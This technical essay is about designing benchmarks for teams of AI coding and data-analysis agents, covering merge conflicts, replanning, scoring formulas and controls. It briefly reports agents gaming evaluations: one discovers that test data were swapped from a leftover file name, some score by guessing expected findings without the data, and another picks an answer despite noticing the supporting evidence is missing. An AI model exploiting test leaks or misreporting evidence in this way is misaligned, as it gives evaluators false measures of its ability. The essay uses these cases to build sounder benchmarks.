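The 256 states contain only correct repairs, so they don't include the factor of 1.25. The designer can write a few plausible wrong repairs by hand and run each one before and after the function beneath it is correct. Wei and colleagues collect wrong repairs automatically. When their model fails to fix a bug, they use the code it leaves as the starting point for a new task. A pilot run of the benchmark would also supply wrong repairs.

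A designer could set the proportions by making three versions of the task with eight bugs each. Suppose every repair takes one step and agents must confirm each repair in a chain before starting the next.

| Bugs | Fewest steps, four workers | Best speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Eight independent | 2 | 4 |
| Four independent, four in a chain | 4 | 2 |
| Eight in a chain | 8 | 1 |

The middle version is the most useful for comparing teams, because it gives them independent work to divide and a chain to keep consistent. The speedups hold only if agents need the tests to find the bugs. An extra 1 in a denominator is easy to spot by reading the code, and an agent that spots all eight bugs this way doesn't have to wait for the other agents.

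### The LATTE results and their ceiling

LATTE and the leaderless team succeeded in every debugging trial. The leader-and-workers team succeeded in 90%, the static graph in 44% and MetaGPT in 32%. Ten trials on each of two models should give every team 20 results, so each success rate should be a multiple of 5%. The 44% and 32% figures are not, which suggests that some trials are missing from those averages.

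The two low scores show that the task can distinguish between some teams. The static graph could not add repair work when tests kept failing. MetaGPT's score is harder to interpret. Its agents tended to put files where their own design specified instead of where the task required, so some of its failures may have had little to do with debugging.

Teams with perfect scores are hard to compare, because one might be far better than another and have had no chance to show it. The debugging task also adds nothing to LATTE's lead over the leaderless team in average accuracy. Even the 90% score is hard to distinguish from 100%. It means two failures in 20 trials, and if two equally reliable teams had two failures in their 40 trials, both would fall on the same team about half the time. The leaderless team did use about three and a half times as many tokens as LATTE. With a stronger model, more of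 the teams would probably score 100%.

### Making the teamwork harder

Planting harder bugs, the simplest remedy, mostly tests how well the model can debug rather than how well the agents work together, because every team fails on a bug that no agent can find.

Adding more bugs of the same kind isn't much better. If a team has a 95% chance of repairing each bug, independently of the others, it repairs all eight bugs 66% of the time and all sixteen 44% of the time. The score falls even though the teamwork hasn't changed. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which combines up to four independent bugs in one program, shows this effect in single models. Every model passed the tests less often as the number of bugs rose, but on tasks that mainly involved calling software libraries, the share of individual bugs repaired changed by less than 5%.

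A better approach is to choose bugs that are easy to fix individually but harder to fix when they depend on one another. The designer gives a single agent each bug in an otherwise correct library and keeps the ones it repairs almost every time. The designer then builds two versions of the task, one with independent bugs and one with similar bugs that depend on one another. If a team scores 95% on the first version and 60% on the second, the difficulty of the individual bugs is unlikely to explain the drop. A tighter limit on rounds can also help, since LATTE's limit of 40 left time to recover from a bad merge.

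The designer can then use pilot runs to remove versions that are too easy or too hard. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* dropped 1,838 of its 7,589 examples because at least seven of nine models had solved them perfectly. Wei and colleagues penalise their bug-planting model for bugs that the repairing model always or never fixes, and give the highest rewards for bugs that it rarely fixes. That suits training, but a comparison of teams needs success rates nearer the middle, where teams can do better or worse. *SWE-growth* (2026) has a second, fixed model attempt the same repairs as the model in training. A designer could do the same, because if the second model repairs a bug that the first could not, the bug must be repairable. The final comparison shouldn't include the pilot teams, because the designer may have selected tasks that one of them happens to find hard.

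### Giving credit for each bug

Scoring each bug separately also makes the low scores more informative. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* takes an agent's edit for one bug, puts it into a program in which all the other bugs are correctly repaired, and runs the tests. If $k$ is the number of bugs and $\hat{C}_i$ is the program that contains the agent's edit for bug $i$, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F(\hat{C}_i),$$

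where $F$ is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A team that repairs seven of eight independent bugs scores 0.875 instead of zero.

This measure also detects a repair that works only while another bug remains. Suppose the mean divides by 5 and the doubling function multiplies by 3. An agent that adjusts the multiplier until its test passes will set it to 2.5. With a correct mean, that multiplier gives 5 instead of 4, so the agent gets no credit for the doubling bug.

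Recall doesn't measure whether a repair broke other code. In the earlier example, the team repaired the only planted bug, so its recall is 1 even though the extra factor of 1.25 broke the doubling function. The benchmark's other measure, precision, is roughly the share of edited lines that were necessary, which is one half here. If recall is 1 but the test suite fails, the team fixed every planted bug and broke something else. This is common even without a team. Among the failed but partly correct repairs that the researchers inspected, 39.2% had fixed every original bug and introduced a new error.

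The final grade should therefore use the whole test suite. *CodeWalk* grades only on the tests that the original bugs broke, because it is meant to measure only bug fixing. In a team benchmark, that rule would fail to detect when an agent fixed its own function but broke a teammate's.

Measuring precision also helps detect when a team avoids most of the coordination by rewriting the library. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of the programs, but its precision was only 39.7%, even though it was told to make minimal edits. In a library of eight short functions, one agent could rewrite everything while its teammates waited, and the team would still get full marks. Rewriting a larger library takes more work, and a record of which agent changed which lines shows whether one agent rewrote everything.

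## Making agents' changes depend on each other, and proving that they do

In the debugging task, two repairs can pass their own tests and fail together, but only if an agent happens to write a repair that compensates for someone else's bug. A designer who wants to measure dependency consistency can't rely on that. A more dependable method is to give two agents separate tasks that overlap, so that even if each agent does its own part correctly, the combined code fails unless their changes are compatible. The designer also has to show that the overlap is real, because two changes to the same file may be unrelated.

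### A clean merge with a wrong answer

Git finds no conflict in the stale price example described earlier, because it merges changes by comparing text and the two agents worked on different functions. One added the cache by editing the functions that read and update a price, and the other wrote a new function for the bulk update.

Even a test of the merged code can miss the error. Suppose the price starts at 100. If a test reads the price, cuts it to 80 with a bulk update and reads it again, the second read returns the 100 that the first read put in the cache, and the test fails. If the test skips the first read, the cache is empty, so the service fetches 80 from the database and the test passes. So whoever writes the test has to know about both changes.

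*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) divides conflicts into three layers. (A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a codebase.) In a textual conflict, the merging software cannot combine the edits. In a build conflict, the edits merge, but the result doesn't compile or fails automatic checks. In a semantic conflict, such as the stale price, the code merges and compiles, but the two changes rest on contradictory assumptions. Build and semantic conflicts appear only after the text has merged, so a count of failed merges misses them.

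### Where the overlapping work comes from

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses pools of features written for 12 open-source libraries. Each pool starts with a slightly modified version of a real pull request. The researchers then added features that developers might want at the same time and that touch the same code. Any two features in a pool make a task for two agents, so a pool of six gives 15 tasks. The 34 pools contain 199 features and give 652 tasks. For each pool, the researchers wrote one solution that contains every feature and passes all the tests.

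The joint solution proves that two agents can solve the task, but not that they need to coordinate. The separate reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of the tasks, but in the other 148 or so, two agents might succeed without coordinating. Pools also produce many closely related tasks. Six pools from two libraries, Jinja and Click, supply 250 of the 652 tasks, so those libraries strongly influence the overall score.

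ParallACT is a benchmark of 155 pairs of requirements for shared code. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, took requirement A in each pair from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing benchmark of real repository tasks. They added requirement B, a new request that a different developer might make for the same code. They built 27 pairs by hand and had GPT 5.6 Sol generate the other 128, using the first 27 as examples. Normally each agent sees only its own requirement.

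In 85 of the pairs, labelled "contradictory", both requirements change the same code in ways that can't simply be combined. One pair concerns a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that checks whether a name is a valid Python identifier. Requirement A is to reject accented letters and the words True, False and None in every version of Python. Requirement B is to add an option that accepts dotted names such as foo.bar. The reference solution for A replaces the body of the function, while the one for B adds the option to the old body. The label is slightly misleading, because one function can meet both requirements by splitting a dotted name at the dots and applying A's rules to each part.

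In the 70 complementary pairs, the agents have to agree on an interface. One pair comes from Vuls, a program that looks for known security flaws. Requirement A is to recognise a family of network switches and output a hardware label. Requirement B is to choose the right software labels for each hardware label. The reference solutions merge cleanly, but both are needed to produce a complete set of labels for these switches.

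Xia and colleagues built their benchmark, STALE, from both project history and planted changes. They collected 685 merged pull requests from Django, a web framework, and formed 4,262 pairs that edited at least one file in common, of which 417 remained after validation. For the planted changes, a script alters the interface of a Django helper function while an agent writes new code that calls it. In one task, the script renames a helper that converts the letters in a phone number to digits. The agent's new function strips spaces and hyphens and then calls the helper by its old name. The function works until the merge removes that name.

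### ParallACT's soundness checks

Mediratta and colleagues ran tests on several versions of the code before accepting a pair. Contradictory pairs had to pass the first five checks below, and complementary pairs the last two.

| Family | Code under test | Required result | Flaw that the check excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Original repository | Fails both agents' tests | The code already meets a requirement |
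| Contradictory | Each reference solution alone | Passes its own tests | The tests reject a correct solution |
| Contradictory | Both solutions applied one after the other | Fails the combined tests | The changes work if someone simply stacks them |
| Contradictory | Both solutions merged by git | Fails the combined tests | Git can do the reconciling by itself |
| Contradictory | A joint solution | Passes the combined tests | No program can meet both requirements |
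| Complementary | Each reference solution alone | Fails the integration test | One agent's work is enough to pass |
| Complementary | Both solutions together | Passes the integration test | The two solutions, or the test, disagree about the interface |

For the Ansible pair, the original function accepts the Czech name křížek and has no option for dotted names, so it fails both sets of tests. Each reference solution fixes its own problem. Because the two solutions rewrite the same lines, neither stacking nor merging them works, but the joint function passes both sets of tests.

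Tests can't show whether two requirements are independent, so GPT 5.6 Sol also reviewed the generated pairs. It rejected any that read like two halves of one job, and any whose instructions mentioned the other agent's work. A person then checked every pair that remained.

These checks prove that somebody has to reconcile the code, but not that reconciling it is difficult. Two solutions can fail to merge just because they edit the same lines. If two developers add unrelated options at the same place in a file, the pair could pass all five checks, although anyone could resolve the conflict by keeping both lines.

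The complementary family has no check on the original repository, and it needs one. Suppose a lookup function returns a list and its caller reads a list. Requirement A is to make the function return a dictionary instead, and requirement B is to make the caller read one. Either change alone breaks the program and both together work, so the pair passes both existing checks. But the original program works too, so a team that changed nothing would pass the integration test. A designer can exclude such pairs by requiring the original repository to fail that test.

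The checks also apply only to the reference solutions, and agents may write different ones. In the Vuls pair, the agent with requirement B didn't know about A, so it built the hardware label itself, and its edits conflicted with the other agent's. On other pairs, two agents might happen to choose compatible designs. A benchmark designer can test for this by running pilot trials in which neither agent knows about the other. If nearly all the trials succeed, the pair doesn't require coordination in practice.

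Mined pairs need another check because pull requests usually start from different versions of the code. In one Django pair, the later pull request started from code that already contained a helper from the earlier one. Starting both tasks from that code would hide the interaction. Xia and colleagues chose a common starting point for each pair and required every pull request's new tests to fail there and pass with its solution applied.

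### One failure in 834 runs, and 105 in 108

Xia and colleagues turn their comparison of separate and merged patches into a count. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the sets of tests that fail with each patch alone, and $F_{AB}$ is the set that fails after the merge, interference is

$$\Delta = |F_{AB} \setminus (F_A \cup F_B)|,$$

which is the number of tests that fail only in combination. Both agents' patches must also pass their own tasks' tests, or the pair doesn't count.

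After the researchers corrected a grading error, only one of 834 runs on the 417 mined pairs showed any interference. On 36 tasks with planted changes to 12 Django helpers, GPT-5.5 produced interference in 105 of 108 runs.

The formula makes the first result weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose agent A adds a feature and a test for it. With B's patch alone, the feature doesn't exist, so the test fails and belongs to $F_B$. The formula therefore excludes the test, even if B's patch breaks A's feature after the merge. The stale price would also score zero, because its test calls a bulk update that is missing from the first agent's code. As written, the formula counts only tests that pass with either patch alone, most of which will test existing behaviour.

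Xia and colleagues describe a different rule for the planted changes, counting a run if the agent's code passes alone but fails after merging with the scripted change, so the two rates may measure different things. A designer can avoid this by comparing the results of each new feature's tests with the results for that feature's own patch, and requiring only the older tests to pass with each patch separately.

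The human patches are better evidence that reviewed history contains few conflicts. In the pairs the researchers examined, they merged without failing any tests. This is expected because if one developer renames a function that another is using, the second developer's code usually fails during testing or review, and someone repairs it before it enters the project's history. The selection of pairs also removes conflicts. In a typical batch, about 36% of candidates dropped out because the two human patches conflicted textually, and those patches may have been the most likely to affect each other.

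The designers put a breaking change into every task and told the agent to use the affected helper, so the 97% rate on planted changes doesn't measure how often agents break each other's work. It doesn't measure skill at coordination either, because an agent that can't see the change can't know the helper's new name, however capable it is. Xia and colleagues say that estimating prevalence would take records of agents working in parallel, from before anyone reviews or repairs the code. Mediratta and colleagues make the same reservation about ParallACT, for which they selected pairs that require coordination.

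Planted changes are more useful for testing what information an agent needs. When the agent received a message describing the other change, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded, including all 36 in which the return type changed. The agent had more trouble when the script added a required argument, because the agent sometimes edited the helper itself and caused a textual conflict. The message came from a template and described a finished change, so it was complete, accurate and on time. Messages between working agents may be incomplete, inaccurate or late.

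The content of a message also matters. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), one agent stored several fields of a program as lists and the other stored them as dictionaries. An agent merging their work passed 30 of 31 tests when it had the full specification, and two when it had only a list of the conflicts. The list was correct about the mismatched types, but an agent also has to know what the finished program should do.

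### How pairs of agents performed

In CooperBench's first results, from January 2026, pairs of agents did much worse than a single agent assigned both features. GPT-5, now an old model, solved 315 of the 652 tasks alone and 183 as a pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also old now, solved 307 alone and 168 as a pair.

Khatua and colleagues report this gap as the share of a single agent's success that is lost when two agents divide the work. Their abstract gives an average loss of 30% across all the models, and the body of the paper gives about 50% for the leading ones. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), co-author Diyi Yang likewise says that paired agents "lose nearly half their capability".

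The published counts support the larger figure. The three leading models solved a combined 858 tasks when working alone and 442 when working in pairs, a loss of 48%. Across all five models, the loss is 46%, or 15 percentage points. A measure that adjusts for task difficulty gives 41%. None of these averages is close to 30%. The abstract of the later conference version says "at least 30%" instead, which fits the smallest adjusted loss for any model, 32%.

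The conference version also helps separate poor coordination from lack of ability. Khatua and colleagues found that the best models still failed about half of the tasks in which each agent could build its own feature. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three, so dividing the work doesn't make the tasks impossible.

When CooperBench's agents could message each other, more of their patches merged cleanly, but they didn't solve more tasks. Average success was 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without. In one Jinja task, two agents had to add different options to the same function. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about which lines each would edit. They never confirmed the default value of the first option, and their patches were inconsistent.

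By May the gap was much smaller. CooperBench (2026), the project's results site, reported success rates of 56% for one agent and 51% for two agents sharing a git repository. Teams with a lead, a shared task list and a scratchpad reached 61%, or 62% with their protocol removed. The structured teams gained no speed from working in parallel, taking a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for one agent.

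ParallACT, from November 2026, compares more ways of organising a pair of agents. The table gives the percentage of requirement pairs that each arrangement solved. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. The open-weight columns show averages over three models, each run in two harnesses, on all 155 pairs.

| Arrangement | Opus, contradictory | Opus, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
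|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| A lead with both, delegating to two subagents | 58 | 77 | 46 | 59 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Parallel, aware but unable to communicate | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| Parallel, free messaging | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| Parallel, messages at checkpoints | 22 | 71 | 27 | 64 |
| One hand-off, A then B | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |

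The unaware Opus agents often wrote patches that worked separately but not together. On the contradictory pairs, agent A's patch passed its own tests 68% of the time and agent B's 92%, and at least one of them passed 98% of the time. Both must therefore have passed on 62% of the pairs, or 31 out of 50, which is also how many the single agent solved. But the combined code worked on only eight pairs (16%), even though Mediratta and colleagues tried three ways of merging it. Letting each agent see its own hidden tests raised the combined rate to only 38%.

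When both halves of a contradictory pair worked separately but not together, git reported a conflict 98% of the time. Among the failures on complementary pairs, though, 53% merged successfully but had mismatched names, function inputs or data shapes. A designer who wants failures like the stale price, which git can't detect, should therefore use complementary pairs.

With free messaging, Opus solved ten contradictory pairs instead of eight, too small a difference to mean much. The agents usually discussed the right code, but they left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before starting to edit. The best messaging arrangement, which combined checkpoints with a separate inbox for each agent, reached 32% on contradictory pairs and 77% on complementary ones. When each agent had the other's requirement as well as a way to communicate, success rose to 56% and 83%.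 Not all of that success came from teamwork, because in 15% of those conversations one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew.

A single hand-off, in which the second agent starts from the first agent's finished code, recovered most of the lost success and used about as many tokens as having the agents work in parallel, unaware of each other. But the agents take turns, so they lose any speedup from parallel work.

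For the open-weight models, success on contradictory pairs in hand-offs fell from 60% to 46% when B went first, so a designer who uses a hand-off for comparison should run both orders. In 23% of the contradictory hand-offs with Opus, the second agent removed at least half of the lines that the first had added.

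## Exploring an unfamiliar dataset: building a task that rewards replanning

LATTE's data-analysis task is more open than its other two, because the team has to decide which questions to ask. The team receives a simulated table of 400 employee records with eight columns, whose names give no clue to their contents, and no description of the data. Mieczkowski and colleagues planted three properties in the table:

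- An employee's satisfaction score is the strongest predictor of whether the employee leaves.
- Salaries form two clusters, because the company has two tiers of staff.
- The share of employees who leave varies widely between departments.

The team must deliver three linked files. The first is a settings file that records what each column means, and every later script must import it. The second lists the findings, with supporting numbers, under five headings: distributions, relationships, differences between subgroups, outliers and missing data. The third is a written summary of at least 100 words. A private test suite checks whether the team found the column that records departures, classified the columns correctly, and reported each planted property in the right direction.

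Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that a fixed plan is likely to do worse here, because promising lines of analysis emerge only as the team explores. The scores support this only weakly. LATTE scored 96%, the leader-and-workers team 94%, the leaderless team 93%, the static graph 88% and MetaGPT 75%. The three teams that were free to change their plans scored within three points of each other. The static graph was eight points behind LATTE, but it also had no way to replace a stalled worker. The teams differed far more in how many tokens they used, from 122,000 for LATTE to 403,000 for the static graph.

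### When a task requires replanning

A task requires replanning if information that arrives during the run changes which subtasks are worth doing, and if nobody can write a good plan without that information. The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose that a team's first finding shows which one of $k$ follow-up analyses is worth doing, and that the team has time for $b$ of them. A team that can replan always does the right one. A team with a fixed plan has to choose its $b$ analyses in advance, so it includes the right one with probability $b/k$. The first team therefore succeeds more often by a factor of

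$$\frac{1}{b/k} = \frac{k}{b}.$$

The factor is 5 when there are ten possible analyses and time for two, but 1 when there are five and time for all of them, because the fixed plan can then include every analysis.

This ratio is called the adaptivity gap in the theory of decisions under uncertainty. It compares the best policy that can respond to results with the best policy fixed in advance. It can't be less than 1, because a team that can change its plan can also keep it. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) treats a gap close to 1 as a guarantee that a fixed plan loses little. For that paper's problem, choosing items of uncertain value with diminishing returns, the gap is $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) constructs a different problem in which the gap keeps growing as the number of available actions increases. Uncertainty alone therefore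 doesn't guarantee that replanning will help much.

The calculation also holds only if the right analysis varies. If every team gets the same dataset, a fixed plan that happens to suit it will do as well as any other plan. The designer needs several versions of the dataset that look alike at the start but require different follow-up work.

A fixed plan can also succeed if the lead gives one worker an open-ended subtask, such as "investigate whatever looks most unusual". The worker changes course along the way, but the team's plan stays the same. To make the team replan, the designer has to include enough independent follow-up work for several agents, so that leaving it all to one is slow.

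### A generic plan for LATTE's dataset

By this standard, LATTE's task requires little replanning. The instructions for the findings file already contain most of a good plan, so a lead who has never seen the data could write one with eight subtasks: identify the columns, run one analysis for each of the five headings, combine the findings and write the summary. The analysis of distributions should reveal the two salary clusters. The analysis of relationships should show that satisfaction predicts departures, and the comparison of subgroups should show that departments differ.

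The team does not know at the start what the columns mean, but it has to work that out first whatever the answer is. Replanning becomes important if the team gets a meaning wrong and a worker notices later, as in the earlier example of the team that analysed the wrong column. This may happen in some trials, but the task does not ensure it.

LATTE's records don't show how much replanning took place. Teams most often changed their graphs by adding a subtask. But the leads usually began with a small graph, so many of the additions may have been parts of an ordinary plan that the lead had put off writing.

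### Guessing the findings

A model may also be able to guess some of the properties without analysing the data. Most people would guess that dissatisfied employees are more likely to leave, and that some departments lose more staff than others. The unhelpful column names prevent such guesses only until the team fills in the settings file, which identifies the satisfaction column for every agent. The LATTE study didn't include a run without the data, so we can't tell how many marks a team could earn by guessing.

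*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested agents on 18 biology questions about single-cell datasets. Agents running on Claude models scored 95% with the data, but still 83% with only the question and some background. Zhang and Li then made versions of each dataset in which the evidence for the correct answer was missing or supported a different answer. An agent got credit for a correct answer only if it also changed its answer or reported a problem when the evidence was missing, and chose the newly supported answer when the evidence was reversed. The Claude agents scored 41% under this rule. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but still chose it as "the only option left".

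On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with an arbitrary identifier. Accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, which is close to chance, while accuracy with the data barely changed. Agents also followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. Hiding names is therefore an effective remedy, but LATTE's task undoes it because the team has to work out what the columns mean.

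A designer can instead keep the numbers and change the labels. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that measures what each agent expects, then presents the same data under different labels. Each of its medical datasets contains 20,000 simulated records with one exposure column, labelled "alcohol use", "exposure X" or "COVID-19 vaccination". In a personnel dataset, the designer could take a column whose high values predict departures and label it "dissatisfaction", "score X" or "size of last pay rise". A team that reads the data should report the same pattern under all three labels.

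### From closed questions to planted patterns

Early data-analysis benchmarks avoided open-ended findings. DABench, from January 2024, had 311 questions with answers in a prescribed format that software could check, according to the survey in *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (2026). DSBench followed with more realistic analysis and modelling tasks. Closed questions are easy to grade, but they specify what to compute, so an agent's findings can't change which work is worth doing.

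More recent benchmarks plant patterns for agents to find. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) inserts a known pattern into a public table, then checks that the pattern is detectable and unambiguous. For example, the outcome may peak in the middle of a column's range. The software divides the rows into five equal groups by their values in that column and checks that one group has the highest average outcome, that the planted peak lies inside that group, and that the outcome clearly rises and then falls. A new random seed produces a new version of the table, which is what a test of replanning needs.

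Six models from 2026 correctly answered 83.8% of SleuthBench's questions about faults in the data, but only 41.9% of questions about how columns affect the outcome. The 83.8% may overstate how often a team would find a fault unprompted, because each question tells the agent what sort of pattern to look for.

Open-ended benchmarks leave more for the agent to decide but are harder to build well. *InsightEval* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) found poorly conceived objectives and redundant insights in an earlier benchmark, InsightBench. If two planted properties are nearly the same, a single analysis earns credit for both.

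Another approach is to keep changing the request. In *LongDS-Bench* by Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), an agent answers about 33 requests in a row on the same data. Some requests change an earlier definition, make a temporary assumption or return to an earlier version of the analysis. The best of five models scored 48.45%, and accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task. Accuracy was close to zero without the data, so guessing can't explain the scores. But the user announces every change, so the benchmark mainly measures whether an agent can keep track of changes, not whether it can recognize when its plan needs to change.

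### Retries, replacements and new plans

A team can recover from trouble without replanning, and a benchmark should record these cases separately.

| Response | What the team does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The same agent repeats the same subtask | A salary script crashes and the worker runs it again |
| Replacement | Another agent takes over the same subtask | The lead gives the salary analysis to a different worker |
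| Replanning | The team adds, drops or reorders subtasks because of a finding | A worker finds that some salaries are monthly, so the lead adds a repair and repeats two finished analyses |

LATTE's leads took a subtask back from a worker in 36% of trials. This changes who does the work, but the lead has learned nothing new about the data, only that a worker is slow. A designer could provoke the same response in any task by slowing down one agent.

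*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates retrying from replanning in ToolMaze, a benchmark for single agents. Some tools fail once and then work, so the agent only has to try again. Others stay broken, so the agent must find another route, or stop if there is none. A fault may produce either an error message or a plausible but wrong result. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models in the LATTE study, completed the tasks when its prompt included a hint about tool failures.

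| Fault | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.25 |
| Fails once, with an error message | 75.50 |
| Stays broken, with an error message | 39.50 |
| Fails once, with a wrong result | 27.75 |
| Stays broken, with a wrong result | 25.25 |

The model's success rate barely fell when it could recover from an error message by retrying, but a lasting fault nearly halved it. A benchmark that only crashes a tool once would therefore barely test replanning. The wrong results were harder still to handle, even when a retry would have fixed them, because the agent first had to notice that they were wrong.

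ToolMaze also makes sure that every agent encounters the fault. If several tools can do the same job, the software breaks whichever one the agent tries first. Teams explore data in different orders, so a benchmark for teams needs a similar rule.

### Changing the conditions during a run

Several agent benchmarks introduce new information while the agent works, but that information doesn't always require a new plan. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone whose apps can change whether or not the agent acts. In one example, the user is meeting a friend to view a property, and asks the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. The agent can plan for both cases before it starts. The best models tested, which date from 2025, succeeded on only about 40% of the tasks in this category, but a failure needn't mean that the agent was bad at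 making new plans.

*ClawArena* (Ji, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent messages and files about a situation such as a service outage, then adds evidence in stages. Under its stricter rule, at least one update in every scenario must change the correct answer to a question the agent has already faced. The researchers found that difficulty depended on the design of the updates, not their number. A dataset designer should therefore prefer one late file that overturns a result to five that only add detail.

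The timing of changes also needs care. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns ordinary tasks into changing ones by adding events that occur at a set simulated time, at random, or after the agent completes a particular action. Triggering events by the agent's actions is the fairest way to compare teams, because a correction that always arrived after two minutes might reach a slow team before it had any results to revise. The agent is notified of some events and has to discover others.

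Yang and colleagues also distinguish a changed task from a changed plan. If the user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00, the task has changed, and the agent only has to follow the new instruction. If the room becomes unavailable, the user still wants a meeting at 15:30, but the agent has to find another way to arrange it. The second change tests replanning better. To check that an event matters, they confirm that the grader rejects a solution that was correct before the event and accepts one that takes the event into account.

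When several agents work at once, a change may affect only some of them. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) includes tasks for up to three robots, in which an update can alter one robot's job while the others carry on. Each task has an undisturbed version and versions with changed instructions, failed actions or interruptions, all starting from the same state. A designer can do the same to see how much a disturbance hurts each team's performance, and whether the team also discards work that was still good.

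### A worked design

These ideas can turn LATTE's personnel dataset into a task that requires replanning. Suppose 240 of the 400 employees work in one office and 160 in another. Half the staff in each office are satisfied, and 10% of satisfied employees leave, compared with 40% of dissatisfied employees. However, the second office recorded satisfaction on a reversed scale.

| Satisfaction scores | Left, among those marked satisfied | Left, among those marked dissatisfied |
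|---|---|---|
| As delivered | 44 of 200 (22%) | 56 of 200 (28%) |
| After correction | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

A difference of six points between two groups of 200 could easily be chance, so a careful team will probably report at first that satisfaction hardly matters. When the team saves its first result about satisfaction, the software adds a note from the survey company that explains the reversed scale. The team then has to correct the settings file and repeat every analysis that used the scores, but it can keep the rest. If the note were there from the start, the team would find it in a routine check of the files and could plan around it. The grader should reject the first report and accept the corrected one.

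The corrected scores then affect which records the team should read next. The company has ten departments, each with a folder of records about people who left. In one department, people leave for a reason unrelated to satisfaction, and its folder reveals why. The designer chooses this department at random for each version and sets the numbers so that the uncorrected scores point to a different one. If the team has time to read only three folders and chooses them in advance, it will include the right one 30% of the time.

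The folders should differ in how many files they hold and what analysis they need. Otherwise a lead could write placeholder subtasks at the start, such as "read the first file from whichever department stands out", and never have to revise the plan. Each folder should also contain enough separate work to occupy several agents.

At least one planted property should be the opposite of what a model would predict. Satisfaction is a poor choice for this, because an agent could mistake a surprising result for another reversed scale. The designer could use salary instead and, in half of the versions, make better-paid employees more likely to leave. A team that always reports the expected direction will then be right half the time. If the designer varies three properties independently in this way, that team will get all three right in only one version in eight.

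A sensible analyst should arguably distrust data that contradict well-established facts, an objection Zhang and Li raise about their own reversed datasets. But in most runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict. Even when the reversed pattern looked biologically ordinary, agents followed it only 67% of the time. A designer can largely avoid this objection by choosing patterns that are surprising but plausible, such as well-paid staff leaving because competitors recruit them.

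The controls use the same versions of the dataset and the same grader.

| Control | What the team receives | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No data | The task and a description of the columns, but no records | How many marks guessing can earn |
| Known columns | The normal task, with the meaning of every column at the start | How much difficulty comes from identifying the columns |
| Early note | The normal task, with the note about the reversed scale at the start | How much difficulty comes from revising finished work |

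In the control without data, the instructions should ask for the most likely direction of each pattern, since a team would have to make up the numbers that LATTE's findings file requires. The early note helps explain low scores. If a team scores 90% with the early note and 60% when the note arrives later, its agents can do the analysis but have trouble revising it. If it scores 60% both times, the low score probably has another cause. If one framework's advantage disappears when every team knows the columns, that advantage probably came from identifying them.

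A team mustn't be able to tell from the files which version it has. During development, an agent discovered from a file name left inside a compressed file that Zhang and Li had swapped some data. They then saved every version, including the original, with the same software.

Before comparing frameworks, the designer should write the best fixed plan they can without knowing which version will come up, and have capable agents carry it out on all the versions. The agents should then repeat the test with a plan they can revise, under the same time limit. If the fixed plan scores almost as well, the task doesn't require replanning, and the designer should add more possible branches or allow less time.

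## Separating the three properties

LATTE's three tasks reward different mixtures of parallel work, consistency and replanning, but they differ in too many other ways for a team's three scores to measure three separate abilities. The times and token counts below are averages over LATTE's successful trials.

| | Data analysis | Debugging | Library extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Personnel records | Signal processing | Text processing |
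| Tests | Private | Public | Private |
| LATTE's accuracy | 96% | 100% | 40% |
| Minutes | 3.2 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Tokens | 122,000 | 227,000 | 98,000 |

Suppose a framework scores well on debugging and badly on the library. It might be good at keeping repairs consistent and bad at working in parallel. The difference could also arise because only the debugging team can run the tests that will grade it and keep working until they pass, or because the library is harder. Extra trials would make each score more precise without showing which explanation is right.

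A larger collection of tasks can have the same problem. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 48 business and software tasks with several interdependent branches of work. All eight application-development tasks require different branches to share resources, so a low score in that category could come from the sharing or from the difficulty of building applications.

Picking harder tasks from general benchmarks doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues sampled 50 tasks from each of three such benchmarks. In GAIA, a set of problems for general assistants, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real code, 98% of the sampled tasks were a single piece of work or mostly sequential. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 the figure was 74%, and only 22% of sampled tasks clearly had branches that depended on each other.

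### A factorial design

A factorial design varies a few chosen features of a task, called factors, and tests every combination of their settings while keeping the rest of the task the same. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, by Mieczkowski and colleagues, used this design. Every dependency structure appeared in every subject, so the choice of subject can't explain the differences between structures. But the researchers specified all the dependencies in advance and note that real teams often have to discover them.

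To separate the three properties, a designer could start with a text-processing library of twelve modules, all about equally long, and vary three things:

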